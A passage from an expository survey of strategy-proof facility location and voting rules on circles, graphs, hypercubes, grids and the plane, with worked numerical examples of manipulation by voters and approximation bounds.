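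For three agents, PCD has a ratio of 5/4. Suppose all three peaks lie on one half of the circle, and the gaps beside the middle peak are x and y, as fractions of the circumference. The middle peak is the best location, with total distance x + y. PCD chooses the peak across gap x with probability y, which adds x to the total, and the peak across gap y with probability x, which adds y. The ratio is therefore

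1 + 2xy/(x + y).

Since x + y is at most 1/2, the ratio is largest, at 5/4, when both gaps are 1/4, for instance with peaks at 12:00, 3:00 and 6:00. The ratio is always below 5/4 when no half of the circle contains all the peaks.

Meir also gives a version for three agents in any metric space, which chooses each peak with probability proportional to the distance between the other two. It too is strategy-proof in expectation, and its expected total distance is never higher than random dictatorship's. The total distance from one agent's peak is the sum of all three pairwise distances minus the distance between the other two peaks, so the rule is more likely to choose a peak with a lower total.

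Its worst-case ratio is still 4/3. If three agents are at the ends of three equal roads that meet at a junction, the total distance is four road lengths from any agent's peak and three from the junction. With n such roads and an agent at the end of each, any rule that always builds at a reported peak has a ratio of at least 2 − 2/n, whether or not it is strategy-proof. This problem does not arise on a circle, because some agent's peak always minimises the total distance.

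### The refuted quadratic rule

Since the best location for three agents on a circle is the peak opposite the longest arc, Meir proposed giving long arcs even more weight by squaring their lengths. On a circle of length 1, this *quarter-QCD* (Quadratic Circle Distance) rule gives each report a weight equal to the square of its opposite arc's length or 1/16, whichever is larger. The minimum weight is meant to keep an agent's own report likely enough to be chosen that lying would leave the agent worse off. Meir claimed that the rule was strategy-proof, with a ratio of 7/6.

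Rogowski and Dziubiński refuted both claims in November 2026 with one example. On a circle of length 8, the minimum weight is (8/4)² = 4. Let the peaks be 0, 3 and 4. Their opposite arcs are 1, 4 and 3, so their weights are 4, 16 and 9, and the expected distance of the agent at 0 is

(16 · 3 + 9 · 4)/29 = 84/29 ≈ 2.897.

If this agent reports 1 instead, the opposite arcs become 1, 5 and 2, and the weights become 4, 25 and 4. The agent's expected distance falls to

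(4 · 1 + 25 · 3 + 4 · 4)/33 = 95/33 ≈ 2.879.

The rule is therefore not strategy-proof. The claimed ratio is also wrong. With honest reports, the total distances from 0, 3 and 4 are 7, 4 and 5, so the expected total is 137/29, about 1.181 times the optimum of 4.

Meir's proof sketch reduces strategy-proofness to an inequality that is easier to satisfy for larger lies, but it checks the inequality only for the largest lie. With peaks at 0, 3 and 4, the inequality holds for the largest lie but fails for small ones.

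### From five agents to any number

PCD becomes less effective as the group grows. In *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD*, Farjoun (2025) proved that PCD's ratio for five agents is exactly 7 − 4√2, or about 1.343. It reaches this value when two agents are at 12:00, two are at about 2:29, and one is at 6:00. The proof is difficult mainly because five peaks can be arranged in very many ways. When one gap covers at least half the circle, sliding an isolated agent in one of the two directions never lowers the ratio. Repeating this leaves either two pairs and a single agent, which two variables describe, or three agents at one point, where PCD is optimal.

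Meir had already used arrangements of the same shape, with larger groups, to show that the ratio approaches 2. Suppose 400 agents are at 12:00, 400 are at 12:09, and one is at 6:00. The best location is 12:09, with a total distance of about 66 hours. The arc opposite the lone agent is nine minutes long, so PCD chooses 6:00 with probability 1/80. The total distance from 6:00 is 4,740 hours, so this outcome adds about 59 hours to the expected total. The ratio is about 1.89. With thirteen agents, an arrangement of this shape gives a ratio slightly above 3/2.

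Random dictatorship does well on the same peaks, with a ratio of about 1.09, because it chooses 6:00 with probability only 1/801. It does worst when all agents but one share a peak, but PCD is optimal there. The arc opposite the lone agent has length zero, so PCD never chooses that agent's peak.

Rogowski and Dziubiński (2025), in *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle*, therefore proposed tossing a fair coin to choose between the two rules. The mixture is strategy-proof because both rules are, and its ratio for any set of peaks is the average of theirs. They proved that this ratio never exceeds 7/4 for any odd number of agents. In the proof, they cut the circle open at a point that no agent's shortest route to the best location crosses. The cut leaves the optimal total unchanged and shortens no other distance, so any upper bound on the ratio for the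 resulting line also holds for the circle.

The guarantee of 7/4 is lower than 2 − 2/n only for nine or more agents, although the mixture may do better than 7/4 in smaller groups. No constant below 3/2 can bound the ratio of an equal mixture for all odd n, because the ratio of random dictatorship is close to 2 for some peaks and that of PCD is never below 1. Rogowski and Dziubiński's computations suggested that 3/2 was the mixture's limit.

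Hau Chan, Jianan Lin and Chenhao Wang proved an approximation ratio of 3/2 in *A randomized 3/2-approximation for strategic facility location on a circle* (September 2026). According to Rogowski and Dziubiński's 2026 paper, this bound holds for every n ≥ 3, including even n. Random dictatorship has a ratio of 2 − 2/n, which is 4/3 for three agents and 3/2 for four, so the new bound improves on it only from five agents on. For five agents, PCD has a better guarantee. Nobody has shown that 3/2 is optimal, and the best possible ratio on a circle is unknown even for three agents.

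### What no lottery can achieve

A lower bound has to hold for every strategy-proof rule. Two lists of reports are enough to show that no strategy-proof rule on a circle has a ratio of 1. Take the peaks 12:00, 5:00 and 6:30 again, and let α be the ratio of a strategy-proof rule.

The lowest total is 6.5 hours, at 5:00, which is 1.5 hours from the third agent's peak. Wherever the facility goes, the third agent's distance is at least

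1.5 − 3 · (total distance − 6.5).

The expected total is at most 6.5α, so this agent's expected distance when honest is at least 1.5 − 19.5(α − 1).

If the third agent reports 7:30 instead, the lowest total for the reported peaks is 7 hours, at 7:30, only an hour from the agent's true peak. For every location, the distance from 6:30 is now at most

1 + 1.8 · (reported total distance − 7).

The agent's expected distance after the lie is therefore at most 1 + 12.6(α − 1). Strategy-proofness requires the honest distance to be no larger than this, so

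1.5 − 19.5(α − 1) ≤ 1 + 12.6(α − 1),

which gives α ≥ 1.0155.

A computer can combine many such comparisons. Meir restricted three agents and the facility to the m points of a finite graph. A rule then consists of m⁴ probabilities, one for each list of reports and each location. The probabilities must add up to 1, no agent may gain by lying, and the expected total must be at most α times the optimum. These constraints are all linear, so minimising α subject to them is a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

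A bound for the whole circle must also cover rules that place a facility between the m points. Rogowski and Dziubiński replace each such location by a lottery over the two nearest points, with probabilities that preserve its average position. If the points are evenly spaced and their number is even, the location opposite each point is also one of the m points, so the distance from each point changes linearly between neighbours. The lottery therefore leaves the expected distance from each of the m points unchanged. Every strategy-proof rule on the circle thus yields a solution of the linear program with no larger α, so the program's optimum is a lower bound for all such rules.

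The replacement fails with three points. On a triangle with sides of length 1, the midpoint of a side is 3/2 from the opposite corner, but each end of that side is 1 from that corner.

Meir had used a similar replacement to obtain a lower bound of 1.0456, but the points depended on the reports. Rogowski and Dziubiński show that Meir's version can turn even a constant rule into one that rewards lying, because a lie changes which points are available. Their version uses the same points for all reports. With 240 points, it gives a lower bound of 1.0591 for three agents. The proof consists of weights for the inequalities, like the 3 and 1.8 in the example, and anyone can check it by adding the weighted inequalities.

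For the upper bound, they looked for rules that choose among the three reported peaks with probabilities that vary piecewise linearly with the reports. Language models ran the search for both bounds, and programs using exact arithmetic checked the results. The best rule that passed the check has a ratio of at most 1.10747, so the optimum for three agents on a circle lies between 1.0591 and 1.10747. This rule does better than the 7/6 once claimed for quarter-QCD, but it has no comparably short description because it divides the possible lists of reports into 23,400 cells, each with its own linear formulas.

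In a separate numerical search, Rogowski and Dziubiński placed equally spaced grid points on the circle and let the probabilities vary linearly between grid positions. With four grid points, the search found PCD again. With 128, it found a rule with a ratio of about 1.0723, calculated in rounded arithmetic.

### Graphs with several cycles

The same programs work for other graphs. The *theta graph* has two junctions joined by three separate routes, which here have equal length. For three agents, its optimal ratio is between 1.0782 and 1.2028.

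Rules that always build at a reported peak cannot achieve a ratio of 1.2028 on this graph. Suppose there is one agent on each of the three routes, all at the same short distance from the same junction. The shortest path between any two agents passes through that junction, so building at any reported peak gives a total distance 4/3 times that of building at the junction. The verified rule therefore also uses 17 fixed locations, where it can build even if no agent reports them.

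These are some of the bounds that Rogowski and Dziubiński found, with lower bounds rounded down and upper bounds rounded up:

| Graph | Agents | Lower bound for all rules | Best verified rule | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 1.0591 | 1.1075 | 4/3 |
| Circle | 4 | 1.0891 | 1.2503 | 3/2 |
| Circle with a side road a quarter of its length | 3 | 1.0497 | 1.1322 | 4/3 |
| Two equal rings touching at a point | 3 | 1.0447 | 1.2500 | 4/3 |
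| Theta graph with equal routes | 3 | 1.0782 | 1.2028 | 4/3 |
| Two junctions joined by six equal routes | 6 | 1.1402 | none reported | 5/3 |

Meir asked whether some graphs are inherently harder than circles. The verified intervals for the circle and the theta graph overlap, so they do not show whether the theta graph is harder. But the numerical rule for the circle has a ratio of about 1.0723, below the lower bound of 1.0782 for the theta graph. If an exact check confirmed that rule, the theta graph would be harder than the circle for three agents.

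Much less is known about large groups on general graphs. The guarantee Rogowski and Dziubiński cite is still random dictatorship's 2 − 2/n, and their strongest lower bound is 1.1402, for six agents.

### When only random dictatorship remains

Peters and colleagues' theorem seems to contradict Meir's result. According to the theorem, the only unanimous and strategy-proof lottery rules on finite graphs without leaves are random dictatorships, which may give agents unequal chances. A clock face with a point at every half hour is such a graph, and PCD is unanimous and strategy-proof in expectation on it. But PCD is not a random dictatorship, because its probabilities depend on the reports.

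This is because Peters and colleagues use a stronger notion of strategy-proofness. It requires that, for every location x, no lie can raise an agent's chance of getting a location at least as good as x. Telling the truth then minimizes the agent's expected cost under every cost function consistent with the agent's ranking of locations. Strategy-proofness in expectation requires this only when the cost is distance.

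PCD fails the stronger test in the example with peaks at 12:00, 5:00 and 6:30. If the third agent is honest, the facility is within an hour and a half of the agent's peak with probability 21/24. If the agent reports 6:00, the probability rises to 22/24. The lie raises the expected distance, but it would benefit an agent who only cared about having the facility within an hour and a half. It would also benefit an agent who wanted to minimize the expected squared distance, which falls from about 4.8 to 3.75.

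Peters and colleagues also allow a wider range of preferences. An agent with its peak at 6:30 may prefer 12:00 to 5:00, although 12:00 is farther away. Such an agent would have another reason to manipulate PCD, but the failure at 6:00 occurs even when agents care only about distance.

Random dictatorship passes the stronger test because no agent can gain by lying, whichever agent is drawn. On a graph without leaves, the theorem implies that 2 − 2/n is the best possible ratio under this test, because giving agents unequal chances of being drawn only raises the ratio. If the graph has a leaf, other rules are possible, such as Schummer and Vohra's rule for a ring with a side road.

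## Graphs with finitely many locations: small cycles, grids and hypercubes

The proof of the circle theorem relies on agents moving their reports by arbitrarily small distances. When the possible locations are discrete, such as bus stops or hourly meeting slots, the smallest move is a whole step, and some onto rules that would not be strategy-proof on a continuous road become strategy-proof. The usual model is a graph in which peaks and the facility must be at vertices, and the distance between two vertices is the number of edges on a shortest path.

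### Jumping over a stop

Dokow, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles*, give a very small example, with two agents and three stops in a row, numbered 0, 1 and 2:

- If either agent reports 2, choose 2.
- If both report 1, choose 1.
- Otherwise, choose 0.

Suppose agent 1's peak is 1 and agent 2's is 0. The facility goes to 0. Agent 1 can move it to 2 by reporting 2 but gains nothing, because 0 and 2 are equally far from its peak. No other lie helps either. The rule is onto and anonymous, but it is not a median with fixed votes.

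On a continuous road, no strategy-proof rule could give these outcomes. An agent with its peak at 1.1 could get 2 by reporting 2, so reporting 1.1 would have to give it an outcome at least as good. That outcome could not be strictly between 0 and 2, because an agent at 1 would then report 1.1. So the facility would have to go to 2, to the right of both reports, which no strategy-proof onto rule allows. This argument does not apply with three stops, because no agent can have its peak at 1.1.

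The example depends on distance preferences. An agent at 1 whose single-peaked preferences are not based on distance may prefer 2 to 0, and would then lie. On a continuous line, the same onto rules are strategy-proof for both classes of preferences, but on a line of separate points, more onto rules are strategy-proof for distance preferences.

Dokow and colleagues prove that an onto rule on a line of stops is strategy-proof if and only if three conditions hold whenever one agent changes its report:

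- The facility never moves in the opposite direction to the report.
- If the facility is more than one step from the stretch between the old report and the new one, it stays where it is.
- If the facility moves, it crosses at least one edge that the report also crosses.

These conditions prevent profitable lies. Suppose an agent with its peak at a reports a point farther right, and the facility moves from x to y. By the first condition, y is to the right of x. If x is at or to the right of a, the facility moves farther from the agent's peak. If x is to the left of a, then x is a − 1 by the second condition and y is at least a + 1 by the third, so the facility gets no closer. On a continuous line, the second condition has zero steps instead of one, which gives Border and Jordan's uncompromisingness.

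The additional rules cannot treat all stops alike. Filimonov and Meir consider an infinite line of stops and require that shifting every report by the same number of steps shifts the facility by that number too. The only anonymous, onto and strategy-proof rules that meet this requirement choose the k-th smallest report for some fixed k, as on a continuous line.

### An inefficient rule on a tree

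On a tree, strategy-proof onto rules may even be inefficient. Suppose that stops A, B and C are each one step from a junction O, and that two agents use this rule:

- If both report the same stop, choose it.
- If exactly one of them reports O, choose the other's report.
- If they report two different ends, choose C.

When the peaks are A and B, the rule places the facility at C, two steps from both agents, although O is only one step from each. Neither agent can get a closer facility by changing only their own report. As long as agent 2 reports B, agent 1 can get only B or C, and both are two steps from A. Checking the other cases in the same way shows that the rule is strategy-proof.

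If agent 2 now changes its report from B to O, the facility moves from C to A. It touches the report's path only at O, so the third condition for lines fails. Filimonov and Meir use an example of this kind to show that the conditions for lines do not carry over to trees, and they prove what replaces them. Think of each vertex off the report's path as hanging from the nearest vertex on that path. An onto rule on a tree of stops is strategy-proof if and only if every change of one report has one of these effects:

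- The facility stays where it is.
- It moves one step towards the agent's old report and one step away from it again, and still hangs from the same vertex of the path.
- It moves along the path in the same direction as the report, and is at most one step off the path both before and after.

In the second case, the agent's distance from the facility does not change. In the third, the facility moves at least one step farther along the path and at most one step closer to the path, so the agent cannot gain. On a continuous tree, the facility can move only along the path.

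Filimonov and Meir also limit how inefficient such a rule can be by showing that it always places the facility at a peak or within one step of a vertex strictly between two peaks. Results that allow all single-peaked preferences, like those of Peters and colleagues on finite trees, do not cover these additional rules. In the example, an agent at B who preferred A to C would report O.

### How long a cycle must be

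On a cycle with finitely many locations, a strategy-proof onto rule need not be a dictatorship. Dokow and colleagues give a rule for cycles of even length, such as a clock face with twelve hourly points. The rule divides the points into neighbouring pairs (12 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). Agent 1's report determines the pair, and the other agents vote on which of its two points to choose. Each of them can change the outcome when the rest are tied. The chosen point may be an hour from agent 1's peak, but every point in another pair is at least an hour away too, so agent 1 cannot gain by lying.

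This rule is not efficient either. Suppose agent 1's peak is at 12:00 and the others' are at 6:00, 6:00 and 9:00. The two agents at 6:00 are closer to 1:00 than to 12:00, so the facility goes to 1:00. Moving it to 11:00 would keep it equally far from the agents at 12:00 and 6:00 and bring it two hours closer to the agent at 9:00. Dokow and colleagues use a weaker notion of efficiency, which rules out a location only if another is strictly better for every agent.

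Agent 1 is nearly a dictator under this rule, in the sense that the facility is always at its peak or one step away. On long cycles, every strategy-proof onto rule has such an agent. Dokow and colleagues determined exactly which cycles are long enough:

| Number of agents | Lengths with a rule that has no near-dictator | Lengths at which every rule has one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 12 | 13 and above |
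| 3 | up to 14, and 16 | 15, and 17 and above |
| 4 or more | up to 14, and 16 | 15, and 17 and above |

For two or three agents, the rules without a near-dictator can be anonymous. Three people can therefore use an anonymous rule to choose one of the twelve points on a clock face, but not to choose one of the 24 hours of the day. For larger groups, Dokow and colleagues cover all the lengths in the table by applying a three-agent rule to the first three agents and ignoring the rest.

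The theorem for 22 or more vertices has a written proof, while the result for three agents and lengths of 15 and 17 to 21 relies on an exhaustive computer search. The written proof resembles the one for the continuous circle, but each step leaves the facility's position uncertain by about one vertex. These errors are small compared with the distances involved on a cycle of 100 vertices, but not on a short cycle.

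For three agents on a cycle with up to seven vertices, the rule that chooses the report opposite the longest gap between reports, with a fixed way of breaking ties, is strategy-proof. This rule minimises total distance, but agents can manipulate it on longer cycles and on the continuous circle. For example, on a cycle with vertices 0 to 15 and peaks 0, 6 and 9, the longest gap is from 9 round to 0, so the facility goes to 6, three steps from the third agent's peak. If that agent reports 11 instead, the longest gap is from 0 to 6, and the facility goes to 11, two steps from the agent's true peak. The anonymous rules for cycles with more than seven vertices are tables found by computer search.

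A near-dictator can make the total distance almost as large as a dictator can. Suppose a cycle has 24 vertices, the near-dictator is at one of them, and everyone else is at the opposite one. The lowest possible total distance is 12, but the facility is at least 11 steps from each of the other n − 1 agents. The ratio of the total distance to the lowest possible total is therefore at least 11/12 of n − 1, and this fraction approaches 1 as the cycle gets longer.

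Adding a shortcut to a graph can remove the dictator from a cycle, whereas adding roads to a continuous network never does. With two agents, every strategy-proof onto rule on a 14-cycle has a near-dictator. Adding an edge between vertices 0 and 7 creates two 8-cycles that share this edge. For this new graph, Dokow and colleagues give a strategy-proof onto rule with no near-dictator. It places the facility at 0 if the agents are on different 8-cycles. If they are on the same one, it uses a median-like rule for that cycle, with a fixed vote at 0. The theorem for long cycles therefore extends to a larger graph only if the cycle has no shortcuts.

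### Yes/no issues and voting by committees

Suppose a club may admit any subset of K candidates, or a parliament may pass any subset of K bills. An outcome is then a list of K yes/no decisions. These lists are the corners of a *hypercube*, a graph that joins two lists if they differ in exactly one decision. The distance between two lists is the number of decisions on which they differ. With two decisions the hypercube is a square, and with three it is an ordinary cube.

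*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) studies rules by which a club decides on each candidate separately. For each candidate, the designer specifies which coalitions of members are winning, and a winning coalition must remain winning when members are added. The club admits a candidate if all the members of some winning coalition vote for that candidate. The requirements can differ between candidates, so one might need a simple majority and another the votes of agent 1 and at least one other member.

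Their theorem concerns *separable* preferences. An agent with such preferences considers each candidate good or bad. Adding a good candidate to a set always improves it, and adding a bad one always makes it worse. The strategy-proof rules under which every set can be the outcome are exactly the rules of voting by committees. Nehring and Puppe point out in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I* that separable preferences are the single-peaked preferences on a hypercube.

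No agent with separable preferences can gain by lying under voting by committees. A vote on one candidate affects only whether that candidate is chosen, and the agent prefers the same decision on that candidate whatever happens to the others. An honest vote can only help bring about that decision.

Under distance preferences, voting by committees is still strategy-proof, but so are other rules. Suppose there are two issues and three agents. Agent 1 decides the first issue. If the decision is yes, agent 2 decides the second issue, and if it is no, agent 3 does. Agent 1 can change who decides the second issue by lying about the first, but never gains by doing so. The lie makes the first decision wrong and at best corrects the second, and under distance preferences all wrong decisions are equally bad. If agent 1 cared more about the second issue, it could gain by lying.

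#### When the majority outcome is bad for everyone

Majority voting on each issue is anonymous and strategy-proof. Under distance preferences it also minimises total distance, because as few agents as possible disagree with the decision on each issue, and it is therefore efficient.

With three issues and general separable preferences, majority voting on each issue can be inefficient. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 vote on projects a, b and c. Agent 1 wants only a, agent 2 only b, and agent 3 only c. Each agent values its own project at 3 and each of the others at −1, and ranks outcomes by the sum of these values. Every project gets one vote out of three, so the group builds nothing, which everyone values at 0. Building all three would give each agent 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

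Under distance preferences, the same three agents prefer building nothing to building everything, because building nothing differs from what each agent wants on one issue, while building everything differs on two.

With two issues and an odd number of agents, no such example exists. If a majority rejects each project, some agent belongs to both majorities, and that agent's ideal is to build nothing. The same argument applies to the other three outcomes.

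### Grids

Many issues have more than two possible answers. A committee that chooses one of three tax levels and one of three levels of defence spending has a 3 × 3 grid of outcomes. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti's *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* extended the theorem to grids, using a multidimensional version of single-peakedness. For any outcome x, an agent prefers every other point in the box between its peak and x to x itself. Under these preferences, every onto strategy-proof rule applies a generalised median rule to each coordinate separately.

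A grid coordinate can be written as a list of yes/no issues. For the values 0 to 3, the issues are "at least 1?", "at least 2?" and "at least 3?". If three agents report 0, 2 and 3, the majorities vote yes, yes and no, so the outcome is 2, the median. The majority decisions never contradict each other, because everyone who votes for at least 2 also votes for at least 1. Only four of the cube's eight corners represent a value, but the vote always leads to one of them. Cycles of stops can be described the same way, but their majority decisions may contradict each other.

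### The 4-cycle and the 6-cycle

A cycle with four vertices is the same graph as a hypercube with two issues, a and b. In order around the cycle, the outcomes are neither issue, a alone, both, and b alone. Majority voting on each issue is therefore strategy-proof on the 4-cycle, and with three agents it chooses the same vertex as the rule based on the longest gap. Its approximation ratio is 1, whereas every strategy-proof onto rule on a continuous circle has a ratio of n − 1.

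Now suppose there are three projects, and the group must build at least one but can afford at most two. Six outcomes are possible, and if we join those that differ in one decision, they form a cycle:

{a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b, c}, {c}, {a, c}, and back to {a}.

The 6-cycle is thus a cube without the opposite corners "nothing" and "everything", and distances round the cycle are the same as in the cube. If the three agents' peaks are {a}, {b} and {c}, a majority rejects each project, so majority voting selects the missing corner "nothing". If the peaks are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, a majority accepts each project, so majority voting selects the missing corner "everything". In both cases, the three peaks are equally spaced round the cycle, like the peaks at 12:00, 4:00 and 8:00 on the continuous circle.

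Under distance preferences, a simple repair works for three agents. The group uses majority voting unless the result is a missing corner, in which case it chooses one of the three reports, fixed in advance for each of the two missing corners. This is the longest-gap rule again. Suppose the peaks are {a}, {b} and {c} and the rule chooses {a}. The agent who wants {b} can get {c} instead by voting for it, but gains nothing because {a} and {c} are equally far from {b}.

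An agent who wanted {b} but preferred {c} to {a} would tell this lie. *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II* (Nehring and Puppe, 2005) shows that if agents may have any single-peaked preferences on the 6-cycle, every strategy-proof onto rule is a dictatorship. With these preferences, the 4-cycle is the only cycle that allows an anonymous rule. On a triangle, no vertex lies between the other two, so every ranking is single-peaked and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Under distance preferences, an agent on a triangle is indifferent between the two vertices that are not its peak, so choosing the vertex with the most votes is strategy-proof.

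Every cycle of length 2k is part of a hypercube with k issues, one for each way to cut the cycle into two equal halves. Each issue is the choice of which half the facility should be in. Dokow and colleagues use these issues to describe all the strategy-proof onto rules on even cycles with 18 or more vertices. Such a rule must have a near-dictator and satisfy two conditions. When a change in one agent's report moves the facility, the report and the facility must both change sides on at least one issue. On every issue where both change sides, they must do so in the same direction.

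They apply the result to machine learning. Suppose several experts label k data points on a line as positive or negative, and each expert's labels switch at most once along the line. There are 2k such labellings, and they form a cycle in which the distance between two labellings is the number of points on which they differ. Choosing one labelling based on the experts' reports is facility location on a cycle. So for any deterministic strategy-proof rule, the worst-case ratio of its errors to the minimum possible grows in proportion to the number of experts. This result extends to linear classifiers in any number of dimensions.

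### Which missing outcomes do harm

If a group can afford at most two of the projects a, b and c, and may build fewer, the only missing corner of the cube is {a, b, c}. A simple majority vote on each project can still choose that corner. With the peaks {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, for example, every project passes because it gets two of the three votes. The group can avoid this by requiring each project to get votes from more than two thirds of the agents. With n agents, passing all three projects would then take more than 2n votes, but the agents cast at most 2n because none of them votes for more than two projects. Nehring and Puppe give an equivalent rule and report that it is strategy-proof.

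No such requirement works on the 6-cycle, where the group must also build at least one project. Let q(a), q(b) and q(c) be the numbers of votes needed to pass projects a, b and c.

- To make sure that not all three pass, the three numbers must add up to at least 2n + 1, since the agents can cast up to 2n votes.
- To make sure that not all three fail, they must add up to at most n + 2. All three fail if each project gets at most one vote fewer than it needs. The agents cast at least n votes in total, so this is impossible only if q(a) + q(b) + q(c) − 3 is less than n.

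Both conditions can hold only if 2n + 1 ≤ n + 2, which means that there is just one agent.

Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997), in *Voting under constraints*, proved that strategy-proof rules are still generalised medians when any set of points may be missing from the grid, but that the winning coalitions on different issues must also satisfy an *intersection property*. This property guarantees that the outcome is feasible whenever every agent votes for a feasible point. In the anonymous case, Nehring and Puppe's version of it becomes a list of inequalities like the two above.

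A budget is a typical constraint on a grid. Suppose an odd number of council members divide at most 10 units of money between two departments. If each department receives the median of the amounts proposed for it, the total never exceeds the budget. A majority of members propose at least the median amount for the first department, and a majority do so for the second. Some member belongs to both majorities, and that member's proposal is within the budget, so the medians are too. With three departments, there may be no member who belongs to all three majorities, and the medians can exceed the budget. For example, the proposals (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5) each total 10, but the medians are 5, 5 and 5, which total 15.

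The 1997 theorem assumes that every agent's peak is feasible, as it always is when agents and facility share the same set of locations. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, call this a strong assumption and show how voting can be manipulated without it. Suppose a club has one vacancy and two candidates, x and y, and a candidate needs the votes of all three members. Members 2 and 3 want only y. Member 1 would most like to admit both, then x alone, then y alone, then neither. Members may vote only for feasible outcomes, so an honest member 1 votes for x, and nobody is admitted. If member 1 votes for y instead, y is admitted, which member 1 prefers. Without the assumption, non-dictatorial strategy-proof rules exist for separable preferences only in very limited cases. If agents value outcomes by adding up a value for each candidate, there may be more such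 rules, depending on which outcomes are feasible.

### Voting under several names

In an internet poll, an agent may vote several times under different names. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no agent can gain by misreporting, adding extra votes, or both. Majority voting and medians are not false-name-proof, because an agent who adds enough votes can outvote everyone else.

On a tree, the *target rule* passes this test. The designer fixes a target vertex, and the rule chooses the efficient vertex nearest to it. If the target is a leaf, this is an extreme rule. Extra votes can only enlarge the set of efficient vertices, so the facility either stays where it is or moves closer to the target. If it moves, it moves away from every agent who voted honestly, because their routes to its new position pass through the old one.

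*False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* shows that a cycle has an efficient, anonymous and false-name-proof rule if and only if it has at most five vertices. The rules for these short cycles check the vertices in a fixed order and choose the first efficient one. Any order works on the triangle, the order 1, 3, 2, 4 works on the 4-cycle, and the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 works on the 5-cycle.

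The order in which the designer checks the vertices affects whether an agent can gain by misreporting. Suppose the order on a 5-cycle is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and three agents have peaks 3, 4 and 5. Only these three vertices are efficient, so the facility goes to 3, the first of them checked. This is two steps from the agent at 5. If that agent reports 1 instead, every vertex becomes efficient and the facility goes to 1, one step from the agent's true peak.

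The impossibility proof for the 6-cycle compares a few lists of reports. It considers only rules that ignore how many agents report each vertex, a restriction justified by an earlier theorem. Suppose the facility goes to vertex 1 when agents report all six vertices.

1. Let the agents' peaks be 2, 3, 4 and 5. By efficiency, the facility goes to one of these vertices. If it went to 2, the agent at 5 would add votes at 1 and 6 to move it to 1, which is one step closer. If it went to 4 or 5, the agent at 2 would add the same votes. So it goes to 3.
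2. If the agent at 2 leaves, the facility stays at 3. Otherwise, the agent at 3 would add a vote at 2 to bring it back.
3. By symmetry, when the peaks are 3, 4, 5 and 6, the facility goes to 5, and it stays there if the agent at 6 leaves.

With peaks 3, 4 and 5, the facility would therefore have to be at both 3 and 5.

Such rules exist on grids with two rows, whatever their length, but not on the 3 × 3 grid, any larger two-dimensional grid, or any grid with three or more dimensions. The result for the cube is correct, but the paper's proof has a gap. It uses the fact that the cube contains a 6-cycle with the same distances, and assumes that impossibilities carry over from such a subgraph to the whole graph. They do not always carry over, because the larger graph may offer efficient locations that the subgraph lacks. For example, the 24-cycle sits in the same way inside a hypercube with twelve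 issues, where majority voting is anonymous, strategy-proof and efficient under distance preferences. For the cube, the gap can be closed. If the agents' reports cover all eight corners and the facility goes to one of them, the three steps above still lead to a contradiction on a 6-cycle through that corner and the opposite one. So on the cube, majority voting on each issue is efficient and strategy-proof under distance preferences as long as each agent votes once, but no efficient, anonymous rule prevents agents from gaining by voting under several names.

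## The plane: medians taken one coordinate at a time

On a grid, a group can choose a location by taking the median of each coordinate separately. The same method works in the plane, where the peaks and the facility may be anywhere and agents rank locations by straight-line distance. With an odd number of agents, the rule is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof, and any other rule with these properties differs only in the direction of its axes. Unlike the median on a line or a tree, it does not minimise total distance.

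### Manipulating the geometric median

The point with the lowest total straight-line distance to the peaks is their *geometric median*. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, use a test for it. A point that is nobody's peak is a geometric median exactly when the arrows of length 1 from it towards each peak add up to zero. If four peaks are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the geometric median is the point where the diagonals cross, because the arrows from that point cancel in pairs.

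Suppose four agents have peaks (0, 0), (10, 0), (1, −1) and (5, 3). The diagonals of the quadrilateral with these corners cross at (2, 0), about 4.24 from the fourth agent's peak. If that agent reports (9, 1) instead, the crossing moves to (5, 0), which is 3 from that agent's true peak.

The fourth agent gains by changing the direction of its arrow. Exaggerating only its distance could shift the average, but it would not move the geometric median, because every arrow has length 1 however distant the peak is. In a large group one arrow has little effect, and Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite a result by El-Mhamdi and colleagues that the geometric median is approximately strategy-proof when there are many agents.

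### The coordinate-wise median

The *coordinate-wise median* places the facility at the median x-coordinate and the median y-coordinate of the agents' peaks. If three agents have peaks (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 5), both medians are 1, so the facility goes to (1, 1), which is nobody's peak.

An agent reports two numbers, and each affects only one coordinate of the outcome. By the argument for the line, a false number either leaves that coordinate of the facility where it was or moves it farther from the agent's peak. If the facility is h away from the peak horizontally and v away vertically when the agent reports truthfully, a lie can reduce neither h nor v. It therefore cannot reduce the distance √(h² + v²), so the rule is strategy-proof.

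Groups can sometimes gain by misreporting together, which is impossible under the median on a line or a tree. If the second and third agents in the example both report (2, 2), the facility moves there. The second agent's distance falls from 3 to about 2.24 and the third's from 4 to about 3.16. Each accepts a small error in the coordinate that already suited it because the improvement in the other outweighs it.

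### Why an odd number of agents makes it efficient

A location in the plane is efficient exactly when it lies in the *convex hull* of the peaks, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. If a location is outside the hull, the nearest point of the hull is closer to every peak. Let y be a location in the hull and z any other location. If every agent were at least as close to z as to y, all the peaks, and therefore the whole hull, would lie on the line halfway between y and z or on z's side of it. But y is in the hull and lies on the other side, so at least one agent is strictly closer to y.

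With an odd number of agents, the coordinate-wise median m is always in the hull. The horizontal and vertical lines through m divide the plane into four quarters, each including its edges. A majority of the peaks are on or to the left of the vertical line, and a majority are on or below the horizontal one. Any two majorities share an agent, so the lower left quarter contains a peak. By the same argument, so does each of the other quarters. If m were outside the hull, some line would separate it from all the peaks. But m's side of any such line contains a whole quarter, and therefore a peak.

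The proof fails for an even number of agents, because two halves of the group need not overlap. Suppose two agents have peaks (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the rule takes the smaller of the two middle values in each coordinate. The facility goes to (0, 0), at distance 1 from both agents, although both prefer (½, ½), which is about 0.71 away.

### The quota calculation

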